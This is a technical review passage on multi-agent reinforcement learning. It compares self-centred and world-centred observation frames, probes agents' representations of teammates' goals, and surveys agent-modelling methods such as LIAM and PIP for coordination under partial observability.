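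World coordinates also allow two agents to combine what they see. Suppose cook A is at $(3,4)$ facing east, and cook B is at $(5,3)$ facing north. A sees a pot two cells ahead and two to the left, and B sees a pot three cells straight ahead. Both sightings convert to $(5,6)$, so the cooks are seeing the same pot. This works only if they use the same origin and the same compass directions. Two private maps that start in different cells do not match until the cooks find a link between them, such as a landmark they have both seen.

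Converting between self-centred and world-centred coordinates takes only simple arithmetic, but *Mind Meets Space* (2025), a review of spatial reasoning in AI, concludes that current systems struggle to do it reliably. It recommends building the conversion in explicitly rather than relying on training to produce it.

### Why agents usually get a self-centred view

If A and everything around it shift together, $q - p$ does not change. If the view also turns with A, the relative coordinates stay the same when the whole scene rotates. A cook that has learned to reach a pot two cells ahead can therefore do so anywhere in any kitchen, whereas a cook with a fixed map may have to relearn this for every location. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* makes this argument for simulated pedestrians, but adds that an overall view in fixed coordinates might help them coordinate.

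Derstroff and colleagues tested the argument on 13 Atari games. Their networks received a list of objects with positions and velocities, either in screen coordinates or relative to the player's character. The comparison changed the coordinate frame without hiding any objects. On a scale where 1 is human level, relative coordinates raised a transformer network's score from 0.54 to 1.10 and a simpler network's from 0.62 to 0.77. When the researchers shifted the whole scene after training, the two networks with screen coordinates lost 50% and 44% of their performance, while those with relative coordinates lost at most about 5%.

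In Tag, the transformer caught the target 22.4 times per episode with coordinates centred on itself, 20.7 times with coordinates centred on the target, and 1.8 times with absolute coordinates. Coordinates centred on a fixed landmark gave only 1.4 catches, although they too stay the same when the whole scene shifts. So the reference point has to be something that matters for the agent's decision, and insensitivity to shifts is not enough by itself.

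Ye and colleagues' arcade experiments show that a fixed view can generalise badly. In one simple game, the key and the door were always to the left of the player in training and always to the right in the test. Agents with the original view won every training level and no test levels. Turning the view with the player raised the test score to 70.5%. In a harder game with five training levels, centring, turning and cropping together raised the win rate on new levels from 0.4% to 22.0%. In a third game, however, turning the view alone reduced the win rate on new levels from 49.0% to 1.5%, while centring and cropping without turning raised it to 90.7%.

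*Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to accomplish human-level performance* (2022) provides similar evidence. In its virtual foraging task, agents that received only allocentric information learned much less well.

A purely egocentric view does not tell the agent which part of the world it is in. Derstroff and colleagues expect the advantage of relative coordinates to shrink in tasks where absolute location matters. If A and B have settled on working in separate halves of the kitchen, a cook that cannot tell the west half from the east will not keep to the arrangement.

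People and artificial agents may also need different views of the same game. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had people play Coins with trained agents. In this game, two players collect coins in a small room, and taking a coin of the other player's colour leaves that player worse off. The researchers gave the agents egocentric views because such views help agents generalise. In pilot tests, people were confused by a view that changed as they moved, so the researchers gave them a fixed view of the room with their character moving around it. The agents could see five cells in each direction, so an agent beside one wall could not see the opposite side of the room. The person and the agent therefore differed both in their coordinates and in how much they could see. A person might think an agent was ignoring a coin that it could not see.

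### An experiment on what another agent can see

The evidence so far for egocentric input concerns how well an agent acts. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) asked which frame is better when an agent must also judge what another agent can see. They took the idea from experiments in which low-ranking chimpanzees got more food when a dominant chimpanzee could not see some of it.

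In their grid world, a learning agent called the Subordinate shares a room with one piece of food and a second agent, the Dominant, which does not learn. The Subordinate gains 1,000 points for eating the food while the Dominant cannot see it and loses 1,000 if the Dominant can. It also loses 0.1 points per time step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Both agents can see far, but only across 180 degrees, so neither can see behind itself. To decide whether the food is safe to eat, the Subordinate has to combine the Dominant's position and heading with the position of the food.

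In the allocentric condition, the network received both agents' compass headings and maps in fixed coordinates. In the egocentric condition, the maps moved and turned with the Subordinate, and the Dominant's heading was relative to the Subordinate's. Both conditions left out whatever was behind the Subordinate, so even the allocentric agent did not see the whole room. Both also included a visibility mask, an extra map marking the cells in view, so that the network could distinguish an empty cell from an unseen one.

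Labash and colleagues first trained the network on labelled starting layouts to predict whether the Dominant could see the food, without having to act. With allocentric input, its accuracy on new layouts exceeded 90% within 4 passes through the training data and was almost perfect by 20. With egocentric input, it reached only about 83% after 20 passes.

They then trained new agents by reinforcement learning, with a recurrent memory, for 20 million steps. This time they also varied the frame of the actions. Egocentric actions were forward, backward, left and right, while allocentric actions were north, south, east and west. With either set, the agent turned to face the way it moved. The table shows how agents with each of the four pairings behaved across all possible starting layouts.

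| Vision | Actions | Ate the food when safe | Avoided it when unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | Egocentric | 93.38% | 99.3% |
| Allocentric | Allocentric | 78.49% | 95.89% |
| Allocentric | Egocentric | similar to the row above | similar to the row above |
| Egocentric | Allocentric | 32.59% | no figure in the text |

These figures follow the published version. The preprint by Labash and colleagues reports the 32.59% for allocentric vision paired with allocentric actions, which contradicts the 78.49% it reports for the same pairing a few lines earlier. The first column of results is more informative because an agent that never ate would avoid unsafe food every time.

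### Why the result reversed

Allocentric input was better for judging what the Dominant could see, but agents did well in the full task only when both their vision and their actions were egocentric. Labash and colleagues attribute this to the need to turn what the agent sees into movement. When both frames are egocentric, an agent that sees food straight ahead should step forward, regardless of its position or orientation.

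If an agent has egocentric vision and compass actions, its current view alone does not determine whether it should go north or east to reach food straight ahead. Ye et al. and Derstroff et al. avoid this problem by converting each chosen action into a compass direction. Labash et al.'s network had to learn the conversion. It could in principle have tracked its heading, since it always started facing east, but the results suggest that it did not do so reliably.

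Agents with allocentric vision and compass actions did not need their heading to choose a direction, because a step east moved them toward food in the east whichever way they faced. They still had to compare their own position with the food's, and learn this comparison for many different pairs of cells.

Results from linear probes support the explanation. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Labash and colleagues trained one on each layer of the four networks to detect whether the Dominant could see the food. The probes did this reliably in three of the four networks and were most accurate around the last convolutional layer and the memory layer. At least two of the weaker pairings therefore contained this information, and their difficulty was at least partly in acting on it. However, a probe cannot establish that a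 network uses the information it contains, and the same limitation applies to probes of agents' memories of their partners.

It is less clear why allocentric input made the judgement easier. Let $p_D$ be the Dominant's position, $u_D$ an arrow in the direction it faces and $q$ the position of the food. Leaving aside cells exactly level with the Dominant, it sees the food if

$$(q - p_D) \cdot u_D > 0.$$

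Shifting or rotating the coordinates does not change this product, so either frame gives enough information to determine the answer whenever the Dominant and the food are in view.

The allocentric network's advantage may have come from how often the same pattern recurred in training. The Dominant and the food always started inside the same five-by-five area, which allows $25 \times 24$ placements and, with four headings, 2,400 combinations. The Subordinate could start in any row of the leftmost column. Each combination occupies the same cells for every starting row in allocentric coordinates, but shifts left or right with the row in egocentric coordinates. If a random 80% of the layouts were used for training and the other 20% for testing, the allocentric network had almost certainly been trained on nearly every test combination, with the Subordinate in a different row. It could have done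 well partly by memorising them.

On this reading, fixed coordinates helped in this experiment because the Dominant and the food kept appearing in the same part of the room. Egocentric coordinates help an agent move for a similar reason, since the same arrangement of agent and target recurs in different places. The experiment therefore does not establish that fixed coordinates are generally better for judging what others see.

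The experiment has other limits. It covers one task, without obstacles, and the food was in front of the Subordinate at the start. The grids also differed in size, with 13 by 13 cells for allocentric vision and 11 by 11 for egocentric vision, because Labash and colleagues wanted the networks to have equal numbers of weights. They also matched the average starting distance to the food. They do not believe that the agent reconstructed the Dominant's view, and they point out that it needed thousands of training episodes, while chimpanzees and children pass comparable tests without training. The Subordinate had to judge what the Dominant could see, but not what it wanted or would do next.

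### Later tests

Later experiments address parts of the same question without repeating the four pairings. *The SocialAI School* (2023) includes a task where an agent earns a reward for eating an apple only if a second agent does not have it in view. The learner did better than one that could not see the second agent, so it was using that agent's position and gaze. It did worse than an agent alone in the room, but that agent received a reward for every apple, so the gap does not measure errors of judgement. The experiment shows that agents can learn such a task, but it does not compare self-centred with world-centred coordinates.

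An agent's own view can interfere with predicting what another agent sees. *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a robot that predicts what a person sees by first generating a description of the scene that does not depend on the viewer, then using the person's position to work out their view. The system learned this from the robot's own positions and observations. When it also received the robot's internal state, which already reflected what the robot saw, it relied on that state and largely ignored the position. It then failed when given the person's position instead of the robot's.

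*Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (2026) studies teams that must coordinate precisely without exchanging messages. Each agent uses a network to estimate the whole team's state from its own partial observations. The paper reports better results than egocentric methods in five environments. "Allocentric" here means an estimate of the overall state, which involves more than changing coordinates, so the gain may come from the estimate rather than from world-centred coordinates.

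An agent can use both frames. *Dense Reward for Multi-View 3D Reasoning with Global Maps and Local Views* (2026) gave a vision-language model different maps for answering spatial questions, without further training. The model scored 41.43 with a world-centred map, 45.52 with a self-centred one and 52.19 with both. It only answered questions and did not act, but Labash and colleagues' results give a reason to try the same combination in reinforcement learning, where an agent could use the world-centred map to judge what its partner sees and the self-centred view to decide where to step.

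## What trained agents represent about other agents

Labash and colleagues' agents learned from reward alone, yet a simple classifier could decode from their internal activity whether the Dominant could see the food. That is a fact about the present scene, and it is less clear whether reward training also makes an agent represent what another agent is trying to do. Cook A is not explicitly trained on B's goal, so A's network will represent that goal only if doing so helped A earn reward, or as a by-product of something else that did.

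### How a linear probe works

To test whether A's network represents B's current errand once A is fully trained, researchers usually use a linear probe, which takes five steps.

1. Freeze the network, let A play several thousand episodes, and record the activity $h$ of one layer at every time step. This is a list of numbers.
2. Label each record with the errand that B turned out to be on.
3. Train a linear classifier on most of the episodes. For each possible goal $k$, it learns a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and it picks the goal with the highest score $\ell_k = w_k^\top h + b_k$.
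4. Test the classifier on the remaining episodes.
5. Train a second classifier of the same kind on A's raw observations and compare the two.

The classifier is deliberately simple because a large network could compute B's errand from the raw positions by itself, and its success would reveal little about A. In the fifth step, if the classifier does better on the hidden layer than on the input, A's network has made the information easier to read, since processing cannot add information. When the network has a memory, the fair comparison is with A's whole history, because the latest observation may no longer include B.

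Accuracy also depends on how predictable the labels are. If B fetches onions in 90% of episodes, a probe that always predicts "onions" is right 90% of the time. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) therefore reports how much of the possible improvement over that baseline a probe achieves, $(\text{acc} - \text{maj})/(1 - \text{maj})$, where maj is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. In this example, a probe with 95% accuracy scores 0.5.

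### Decoding a teammate's target

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, applied this method to a task from the Multi-Particle Environments. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding or agreeing in advance who would go where. Each agent received 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents relative to itself. This self-centred view included every agent but left out the others' velocities. The networks also had no memory, so an agent could not tell which way its teammates were moving and could judge their targets only from everyone's current positions.

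The agents trained for 100,000 episodes with a critic that received every agent's observations and actions. Matiisen and colleagues then recorded 4,000 episodes and trained a separate probe for each of the 25 time steps to predict which landmark each agent would finally cover. Probes on the first hidden layer identified a teammate's landmark with 50% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. An extended journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), reports 55% to 80%. In both versions, probes on the second hidden layer were less accurate, and probes on the observations or the actions were close to chance.

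Accuracy was above chance from the first time step. The journal version suggests that the network may predict that each agent will go to the nearest landmark. A linear classifier cannot compare distances from raw coordinates, which would explain why the probes on the observations failed even though the observations contained the positions. Accuracy stayed below 100% even at the last step, perhaps because an agent needs to predict only whether its own landmark will be free, not which teammate will take each other landmark.

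However, 33% may be too low a baseline for guessing. The first layer also contained the agent's own target. If teammates always went elsewhere, a probe could use this to rule out one landmark and be right half the time, with no information about either teammate. The agents often failed to divide up the landmarks, which made this shortcut less reliable, and it cannot account for an accuracy of 70% or 80%. Testing the probe separately for each of the agent's own targets would remove the shortcut.

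Matiisen and colleagues also tested their agents with unfamiliar partners. Under the standard training method, the agents had developed favourite landmarks. In one run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes. The researchers paired agent 3 with two scripted partners that each went straight to a fixed landmark, which left one free. The team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was free, but in only 5% when landmark 1 was free and 2% when landmark 2 was free. Although agent 3 could see where both partners were, it rarely took the free landmark unless it was landmark 3.

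If an agent always favours the same target, a probe can predict that target without any information about the current episode. The reported probe accuracies therefore come from a different set of agents, for which the researchers shuffled the order of agents in each observation every episode. According to the journal version, the standard agents' success rate fell from 55% with their training partners to 31% with scripted ones, while the shuffled agents' rate fell only from 43% to 40%. The shuffled agents encoded their teammates' targets, and using this information may have made their drop smaller. But shuffling also discouraged agents from favouring a fixed target, which could explain the result by itself.

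### What recurrent agents remember about a partner

The intention-decoding study is now mainly of historical interest, since its agents had no memory and could see everyone. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with recurrent memory in Overcooked, using only task rewards. Partners differed in how fast they did two subtasks, filling the pot and serving the soup. The trained agent could use an extra action to choose which subtask its partner worked on, so it did not need to infer the partner's intention, but inferring the partner's ability was useful.

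At the start of an episode, probes for the partner's speed did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy improved as the agent gained experience with its partner. Accuracy was highest for agents that had trained with many partners and could assign them subtasks, and much lower for agents that had trained with many partners but could not assign subtasks. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents model their partner when doing so is useful for the task.

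One of their comparisons complicates this conclusion. They also trained an agent with a single, unchanging partner, which gave it no reason to learn how partners differ. Yet probes recovered more about a new partner's speed from this agent's memory than from the memory of the agent without control. A fast partner fills the pot sooner, so any memory that tracks the pot probably contains some information about the partner's speed. Probes can decode this kind of information even if the agent never learned to use it.

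In a further experiment, the agent could not see its partner. It received only its own location, its direction and what it was holding, while its partners ranged from competent to erratic. Agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. An agent can evidently adapt to a partner through the partner's effects on the kitchen, much as Cook A can learn something from a missing onion. But evidence about competence accumulates because competence stays the same for a whole episode, whereas an errand may be over before its effects reach Cook A.

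An agent cannot remember information it never received. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), each agent had a private state with three possible values. Probes of the other agent's memory identified this state at chance (33%) before any messages had arrived, and 99.9% of the time after two rounds of messages.

### Using information without inferring intentions

Comparing agents' behaviour is a more direct way to find out whether they use information about others. In the apple task from *The SocialAI School*, the learner outscored an agent that could not see its peer, so information about the peer did affect its behaviour. This comparison matters because an agent can get some reward without social information, for example by eating apples surrounded by obstacles. The learner did not outscore an agent that trained with no peer present.

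This result has the opposite weakness to a probe's, because it does not show what the network represents. An agent with no general grasp of what the peer sees could still outperform the agent that cannot see the peer by following a rule such as "eat when the peer faces away". The agents also received a bonus for looking at things they had rarely seen during the episode, which gave them a reason to look at the peer that ordinary task reward would not have provided.

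Agents that train together may not need to infer anything. If A always fetches onions and B always fetches dishes, they coordinate well and neither has to watch the other. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) demonstrated this with a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions. All four share a reward for correct predictions, and each sees what its two neighbours did on the previous step. Agents with recurrent memory scored 9.97, and agents without it scored 9.59. Agents that received no observations still scored about 9, because the group had settled on actions that they could all predict.

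When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules, the scores of all versions fell to between 4.0 and 4.8. They then trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point, so that no convention could work. This time the recurrent agents learned to identify the cycle and predict the next action, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. This showed that the networks were capable of inference, which the first version of the game had not required.

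Allchin found that success and encoding can also occur without each other in a single agent. The agent chose some of the symbols in a sequence, a random process chose the rest, and the agent earned a reward if a hidden counter ended in the right state. Some agents encoded the counter's state but still controlled it poorly, and a few earned a high reward without encoding it. A high score in the kitchen is therefore weak evidence that A represents B's goal, and a successful probe is weak evidence that A acts on it.

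### Concepts from beyond the local view

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, build the connection between encoding and use into the network. Each agent summarises its history in 16 "concept" slots, and its estimates of how good each action is depend only on such slots. A slot has one list of numbers for "present", $c^+$, and another for "absent", $c^-$. The network mixes them according to a probability $p$:

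$$c = p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^-.$$

These concepts come from additional training objectives rather than from ordinary reward. The objectives require the slots to reconstruct the agent's own observation, to predict the next concepts and, when combined across the team, to reconstruct the full state. The agents also receive a bonus for reaching situations where the prediction of the next concepts is poor. Even while the agents are acting, a summary of the whole team's concepts determines how much weight each slot gets. Because this summary is a form of shared state, the results do not show what an agent can infer from its own observations alone.

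In Level-Based Foraging, six agents collected four food items on a 10-by-10 grid, with a view radius of 2, 4 or 8 cells. Sun and colleagues' method earned similar final rewards at all three radii. A competing method, which uses a masked autoencoder to deal with missing information, did substantially worse at radii 2 and 4 and about as well at 8. Sun and colleagues credit the concept representation, but pooling the agents' observations could account for much of the advantage. At radius 2, each agent sees 25 cells, so the six views total up to 150 cells on a grid of 100. Even with a lot of overlap, the team may together see most of the grid.

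In StarCraft, agents trained with the method won more than 90% of battles on one very hard map, where the win rate dropped sharply without the exploration bonus. On another map, with three units against five, Sun and colleagues tested which concepts the agents relied on by forcing one slot at a time to "absent" ($p = 0$) or "present" ($p = 1$) and running ten battles with each setting. Without interference, the agents won every battle. The table gives some of the win rates.

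| What the slot mainly tracks | Forced to "absent" | Forced to "present" |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| The agent itself | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Enemy 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The agents clearly depended on some of the slots. The teammate slots had little measurable effect, since a win rate of 0.90 means one defeat in ten battles. The agents may still have used information about their teammates, because it also reached them through the team summary and possibly through other slots. Sun and colleagues labelled each slot by checking which part of the reconstructed observation changed most when the slot changed, so "Teammate 1" means something like that unit's visible state, not its intentions. Forcing a slot to an extreme value may also disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the label.

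### Editing the represented goal

A more precise test changes only the represented goal and checks whether behaviour changes accordingly. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this for an agent's own plans in Sokoban, a fully visible puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their probes predicted from the network's activity which way the agent would later step onto each square. Adding the probes' weight vectors to that activity made the agent take a long route instead of its usual short one in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. The success rates for changing the routes along which the agent pushed boxes were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

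In the kitchen, the corresponding edit would be

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(w_{\text{dishes}} - w_{\text{onions}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets its strength. If A had been about to fetch the dish because B seemed to be after the third onion, the edit should send A for the onion. Random vectors of the same size should not have this effect. The opposite edit removes the component of $h$ along this direction. If A then coordinates as well as before, it did not need that component, although another copy of the information may remain elsewhere in the network. An agent with a separate belief module, like the one in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), also allows a cruder test, which is to switch the module off.

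Even a successful edit could mislead, because B's goal and A's own plan are normally linked. The vector for "B wants dishes" may instead encode "I am fetching the onion". A researcher could separate the two by repeating the edit when the pot still needs two onions. A should then fetch an onion whichever errand B is on, so changing A's belief about B should not affect A's next trip. If the opposite edit, towards "B wants onions", sends A for a dish, the edit has probably overwritten A's plan.

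The episode also has to continue after the edit. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a changed action alters the history that later decisions depend on, so measuring only the next action can miss the effect on the group. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) similarly distinguishes changing a model's immediate answer from correctly predicting the different future that would follow.

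A small window makes another test possible. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest transplanting an agent's memory into a later episode to see whether it helps with the same partner. One could adapt this by running two episodes that differ only in whether B turns towards the onions or the dishes before leaving A's view. A's window is then the same in both, so the researcher can swap the two memories without contradicting what A sees. If swapping them changes A's next errand, A is using what it remembers of B's turn.

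## Learning to model other agents from one's own observations

Reward for soup trains Cook A only weakly and indirectly to remember which way its partner turned. Researchers can train this memory more directly by also having the network predict the partner. A simulator makes this easy because it can record where Cook B was, what B saw and what B did.

The common recipe adds two networks to the policy. An encoder $f$ reads Cook A's own history and compresses it into a list of numbers $z_t$, which serves as A's agent model. A decoder $d$ then has to predict some fact $y_t$ about B from $z_t$, such as B's observation, action or position. If $\ell$ measures the prediction error, then

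$$z_t = f(h_A^t), \qquad \text{minimise } \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(d(z_t),\, y_t)\big], \qquad a_A^t \sim \pi_A(\cdot \mid o_A^t, z_t).$$

The facts $y_t$ are privileged information that affects the encoder's weights during training. Once deployed, the cook computes $z_t$ from its own window and no longer needs the decoder. The limit set by A's history still applies, so training only improves how well A interprets that history. For example, after thousands of episodes, the encoder may have learned that cooks who leave to the left with empty hands usually return with an onion.

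### Self Other-Modeling and LIAM

Self Other-Modeling, which Raileanu and colleagues introduced in 2018, infers goals explicitly. Each agent's policy takes a goal as one of its inputs. To work out what B wants, A puts itself in B's place and looks for the goal that would have made its own policy choose B's actions. In simplified form,

$$\hat g = \arg\max_g \sum_t \log \pi_A(a_B^t \mid s_B^t, g),$$

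where $s_B^t$ is the situation from B's position. This is Bayesian goal recognition with equal priors, with A's own policy supplying the likelihood. A needs no separate model of B, but it assumes that B behaves as A would. The method also presumes that every agent pursues one goal from a fixed list, as Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out. And A has to see what B does, which a small window often prevents.

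Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to see the other agent's actions. Their method, local information agent modelling (LIAM), uses a recurrent encoder and the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\,\lVert d_o(z_t) - o_B^t\rVert^2 - \log d_a(a_B^t \mid z_t)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the length of the episode. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing what B sees, and the second penalises giving a low probability to the action B takes. Only these prediction errors train the encoder. The reward trains the policy that uses the encoding.

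When A is unsure where B is, squared error favours predicting the average of B's possible positions. If B is equally likely to be four cells to the left or four to the right, the prediction with the smallest expected error is halfway between them, where B certainly is not. The reconstruction therefore doesn't show which positions are possible or how likely each one is, although the encoding may contain more information than the decoder outputs.

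Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three tasks. In each task, the learning agent faced one of ten fixed policies, drawn at random every episode, and was not told which.

- In double speaker-listener, two agents each have to reach the landmark of their own colour. An agent cannot see its own colour, but its partner can and sends it messages.
- In Level-Based Foraging, two agents collect four food items on a 20-by-20 grid. The learning agent sees four cells in every direction, or at most 81 of the 400 cells, while its partner sees everything.
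- In predator-prey, the learning agent is the prey and sees only nearby predators and obstacles.

The experiments compared LIAM with two reference agents. One had a recurrent policy but no agent model, and the other received the modelled agent's actual observations and actions during execution as well as training. LIAM's returns were closer to those of the better-informed agent in all three tasks. Memory alone does not explain LIAM's advantage over the agent without a model, since that agent also had a memory. In double speaker-listener, a version of LIAM that reconstructed only the learning agent's own data did worst of all the variants, which suggests that the benefit came from training on the other agent's data.

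These results are weaker evidence about intentions than they may seem, because in double speaker-listener the learning agent infers its own goal from its partner's behaviour. It can see its partner's colour, so it already knows the partner's goal, but it cannot see its own colour, which is part of the partner's observation. After ten steps, LIAM's reconstruction of that observation contained the right colour more than 90% of the time. In one episode, the values for the three colours all started near 0.3, as expected from an average over equally likely colours. By step 7 the agent favoured blue and walked towards the blue landmark. It kept trying different messages and watching the partner's reactions, and after the tenth exchange it turned towards the correct red landmark.

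Predictions of the other agent's actions were less accurate in foraging and predator-prey, which Papoudakis and colleagues attribute to the times when that agent was out of view. They also state that LIAM can learn only the other agent's average behaviour if that agent's actions never affect what the learning agent observes.

### What newer methods predict

LIAM's training data include what the other agent saw, which is hard to record when that agent is a person. Ma, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training their encoder only on the learning agent's own observations. They take two stretches of the same episode, blank out some steps in one, and train the encoder to encode the two similarly and stretches from other episodes differently. The other agent keeps the same policy throughout an episode, so recognising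 its style helps the encoder match the two stretches, but so does anything else that stays constant, such as the position of an obstacle. In the predator-prey environment, the encodings did group by the predators' policies.

This method improved performance by at least 28% over an agent without a model in foraging, predator-prey and two StarCraft scenarios, and outperformed LIAM. In predator-prey, a separate network using the encoding could predict the other agents' actions with more than 70% accuracy after 30 steps, while a comparison network given only the current observation stayed below 50%. Part of that gap may come simply from access to earlier observations. The encoding is better suited to recognising a stable habit than a change of goal, because training makes the encodings of two stretches of one episode similar even if the other agent changed its goal between them.

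*MA2E* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in missing parts of its input. During training, the network receives the recent observations and actions of a whole team, with some agents' data removed entirely, and has to reconstruct the missing data. While acting, each agent inputs its own data and treats the data of all its teammates as missing. On four StarCraft maps, agents with this module won about as often as agents that received full observations.

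On four of six maps, the module also did better than three methods that let agents exchange messages. On the other two, the best of those methods had higher win rates than the module, 81% against 48% and 97% against 79%. These win rates were measured after one or two million training steps, so they partly reflect how fast each method learns.

On one map, Kang and colleagues measured the error in the module's estimate of a teammate's position. The error fell from 0.99 before training to 0.40 after pre-training and 0.36 after further training alongside the policy. The pre-training data came from agents acting at random, so most of the improvement cannot have come from learning what purposeful teammates want. It probably came from regularities in the game, such as where units start and how they move. Kang and colleagues also warn that the module can infer very little about teammates whose views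 do not overlap with the agent's own. This is consistent with the foraging experiment by Sun and colleagues, where a masked autoencoder did much worse with small view radii than with a large one.

Predicting everything a teammate sees may waste effort on details that do not matter or that nobody could guess. Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration*, therefore train a filter $w$, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature of the teammates' observations. The reconstruction error is

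$$\lVert \tilde w \cdot o_{\text{others}} - w \cdot \hat o_{\text{others}} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat o$ is the prediction and $\tilde w$ is a copy of the filter that stabilises training. A weight near zero removes a feature from the task. Setting all weights to zero would remove the error as well, so another term in the loss rewards large weights. An additional critic receives the filtered observations and steers the filter towards features that help predict reward.

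The full method outperformed a version of LIAM that Kontogiannis and colleagues had adapted for several learning agents. The method also gives agents a bonus for reaching situations with unfamiliar encodings. In foraging tasks with rare rewards, it failed completely without this bonus, so modelling teammates was not enough. In a landmark-covering task with frequent rewards, the method without the bonus still outperformed its competitors, which is clearer evidence that the modelling itself helps.

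Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared four prediction targets by training a separate encoder for each: the opponents' next actions, the opponents' current observations, the state one or two steps ahead, and the agent's own total reward over the next few steps. No target was best in every environment. Predicting reward worked best in predator-prey and foraging but poorly in a simplified form of poker, where predicting the opponent's observation was best because that observation includes the hidden card. Predicting actions was generally weak but competitive in a football game. A network that learned to weight the four encodings matched or beat the best single one in three of the four environments and came close in poker.

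In a predator-prey experiment, they compared the usual prey, which sees only nearby predators, with one that sees all predators at any distance. Two simpler ways of adding the same prediction targets improved on an agent without a model only when distant predators were hidden. The weighted combination helped in both cases, but more when distant predators were hidden. An agent model can therefore be useful even with a full view, since the visible state does not show how an opponent will behave. Some of the larger gain with hidden predators may come from remembering where they were, because the encoders had a memory and the agent without a model did not.

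### PIP: generating varied partners

A cook with a small observation window also has to work with unfamiliar partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, from October 2026, tests this directly. Its method, PIP, combines an agent model with a new way of generating training partners.

The main test is Burrito-PO, a kitchen game in which two cooks chop, grill and boil ingredients, assemble burritos and wash plates. Each cook sees a seven-by-seven window centred on itself. The researchers chose this size after measuring how often trained cooks saw each other. The cooks never saw each other in one layout with a three-by-three window, and saw each other most of the time in every layout with a nine-by-nine window.

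To produce training partners, the researchers recorded 1,728 episodes played by pairs of 24 trained policies. They then trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses a cook's behaviour over a stretch of play into 16 numbers and learns to reproduce the cook's actions from them. Drawing new values for the 16 numbers gives a new partner. But different styles of play can look alike through a small window, in which case the autoencoder gives them similar values and generates a narrower range of partners.

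PIP's remedy is to train two autoencoders in turn. The teacher receives every cell that at least one of the two cooks can see, while the student receives only the view of the cook whose behaviour it encodes. The student's loss includes a penalty for departing from the teacher's codes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{autoencoder}} + 10 \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\text{teacher}}(z) \,\Vert\, q_{\text{student}}(z)\big).$$

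The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In this direction, it heavily penalises the student for assigning almost no probability to a code that is likely under the teacher's distribution, which helps preserve variety. The teacher still cannot observe kitchen cells that lie outside both windows.

The student's codes separated different partners more clearly than those of autoencoders trained without a teacher. It is not obvious why the wider view should help, because the encoded cook chose its actions without it. The other cook's window may show the results of those actions, such as what happened to a plate left on a counter, which would help distinguish styles that look alike at the moment of acting. The deployed cook uses neither the teacher nor the student autoencoder.

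### PIP: predicting a hidden partner

PIP's agent model is a recurrent network whose memory is separate from the policy's. It predicts the partner's behaviour and location from the cook's own observations alone.

The behaviour belief has a short-term and a long-term part. The short-term target is the mix of actions that the partner takes over the next nine steps, with earlier actions counting for more:

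$$q(a) \propto \sum_{k=1}^{9} 0.9^{\,k-1}\; \mathbf{1}[a_B^{t+k} = a].$$

Suppose Cook B goes left for four steps and then up for five. The short-term target is 56% "left" and 44% "up", because earlier steps get more weight. The long-term target is a similar mix of the moves from the tenth step to the end of the episode, but its weights decline more slowly, by 3% per step. It reflects general habits more than the current errand.

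The location belief is a distribution over blocks of two by two cells. The network predicts the partner's current block and its block 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead. Its training target is a mixture:

$$\tilde b = 0.4\, g_{\text{true}} + 0.6\, g_{\text{reach}}.$$

The first component is concentrated around the partner's true position at that time. The second, the reachability prior, covers the blocks that the partner could have reached since the cook last saw it. After three steps without a sighting, it covers all blocks within a distance of three, and after more than 50, it covers the whole map evenly. Without this prior, the model would be trained to give a precise answer even when the cook's history could not support one.

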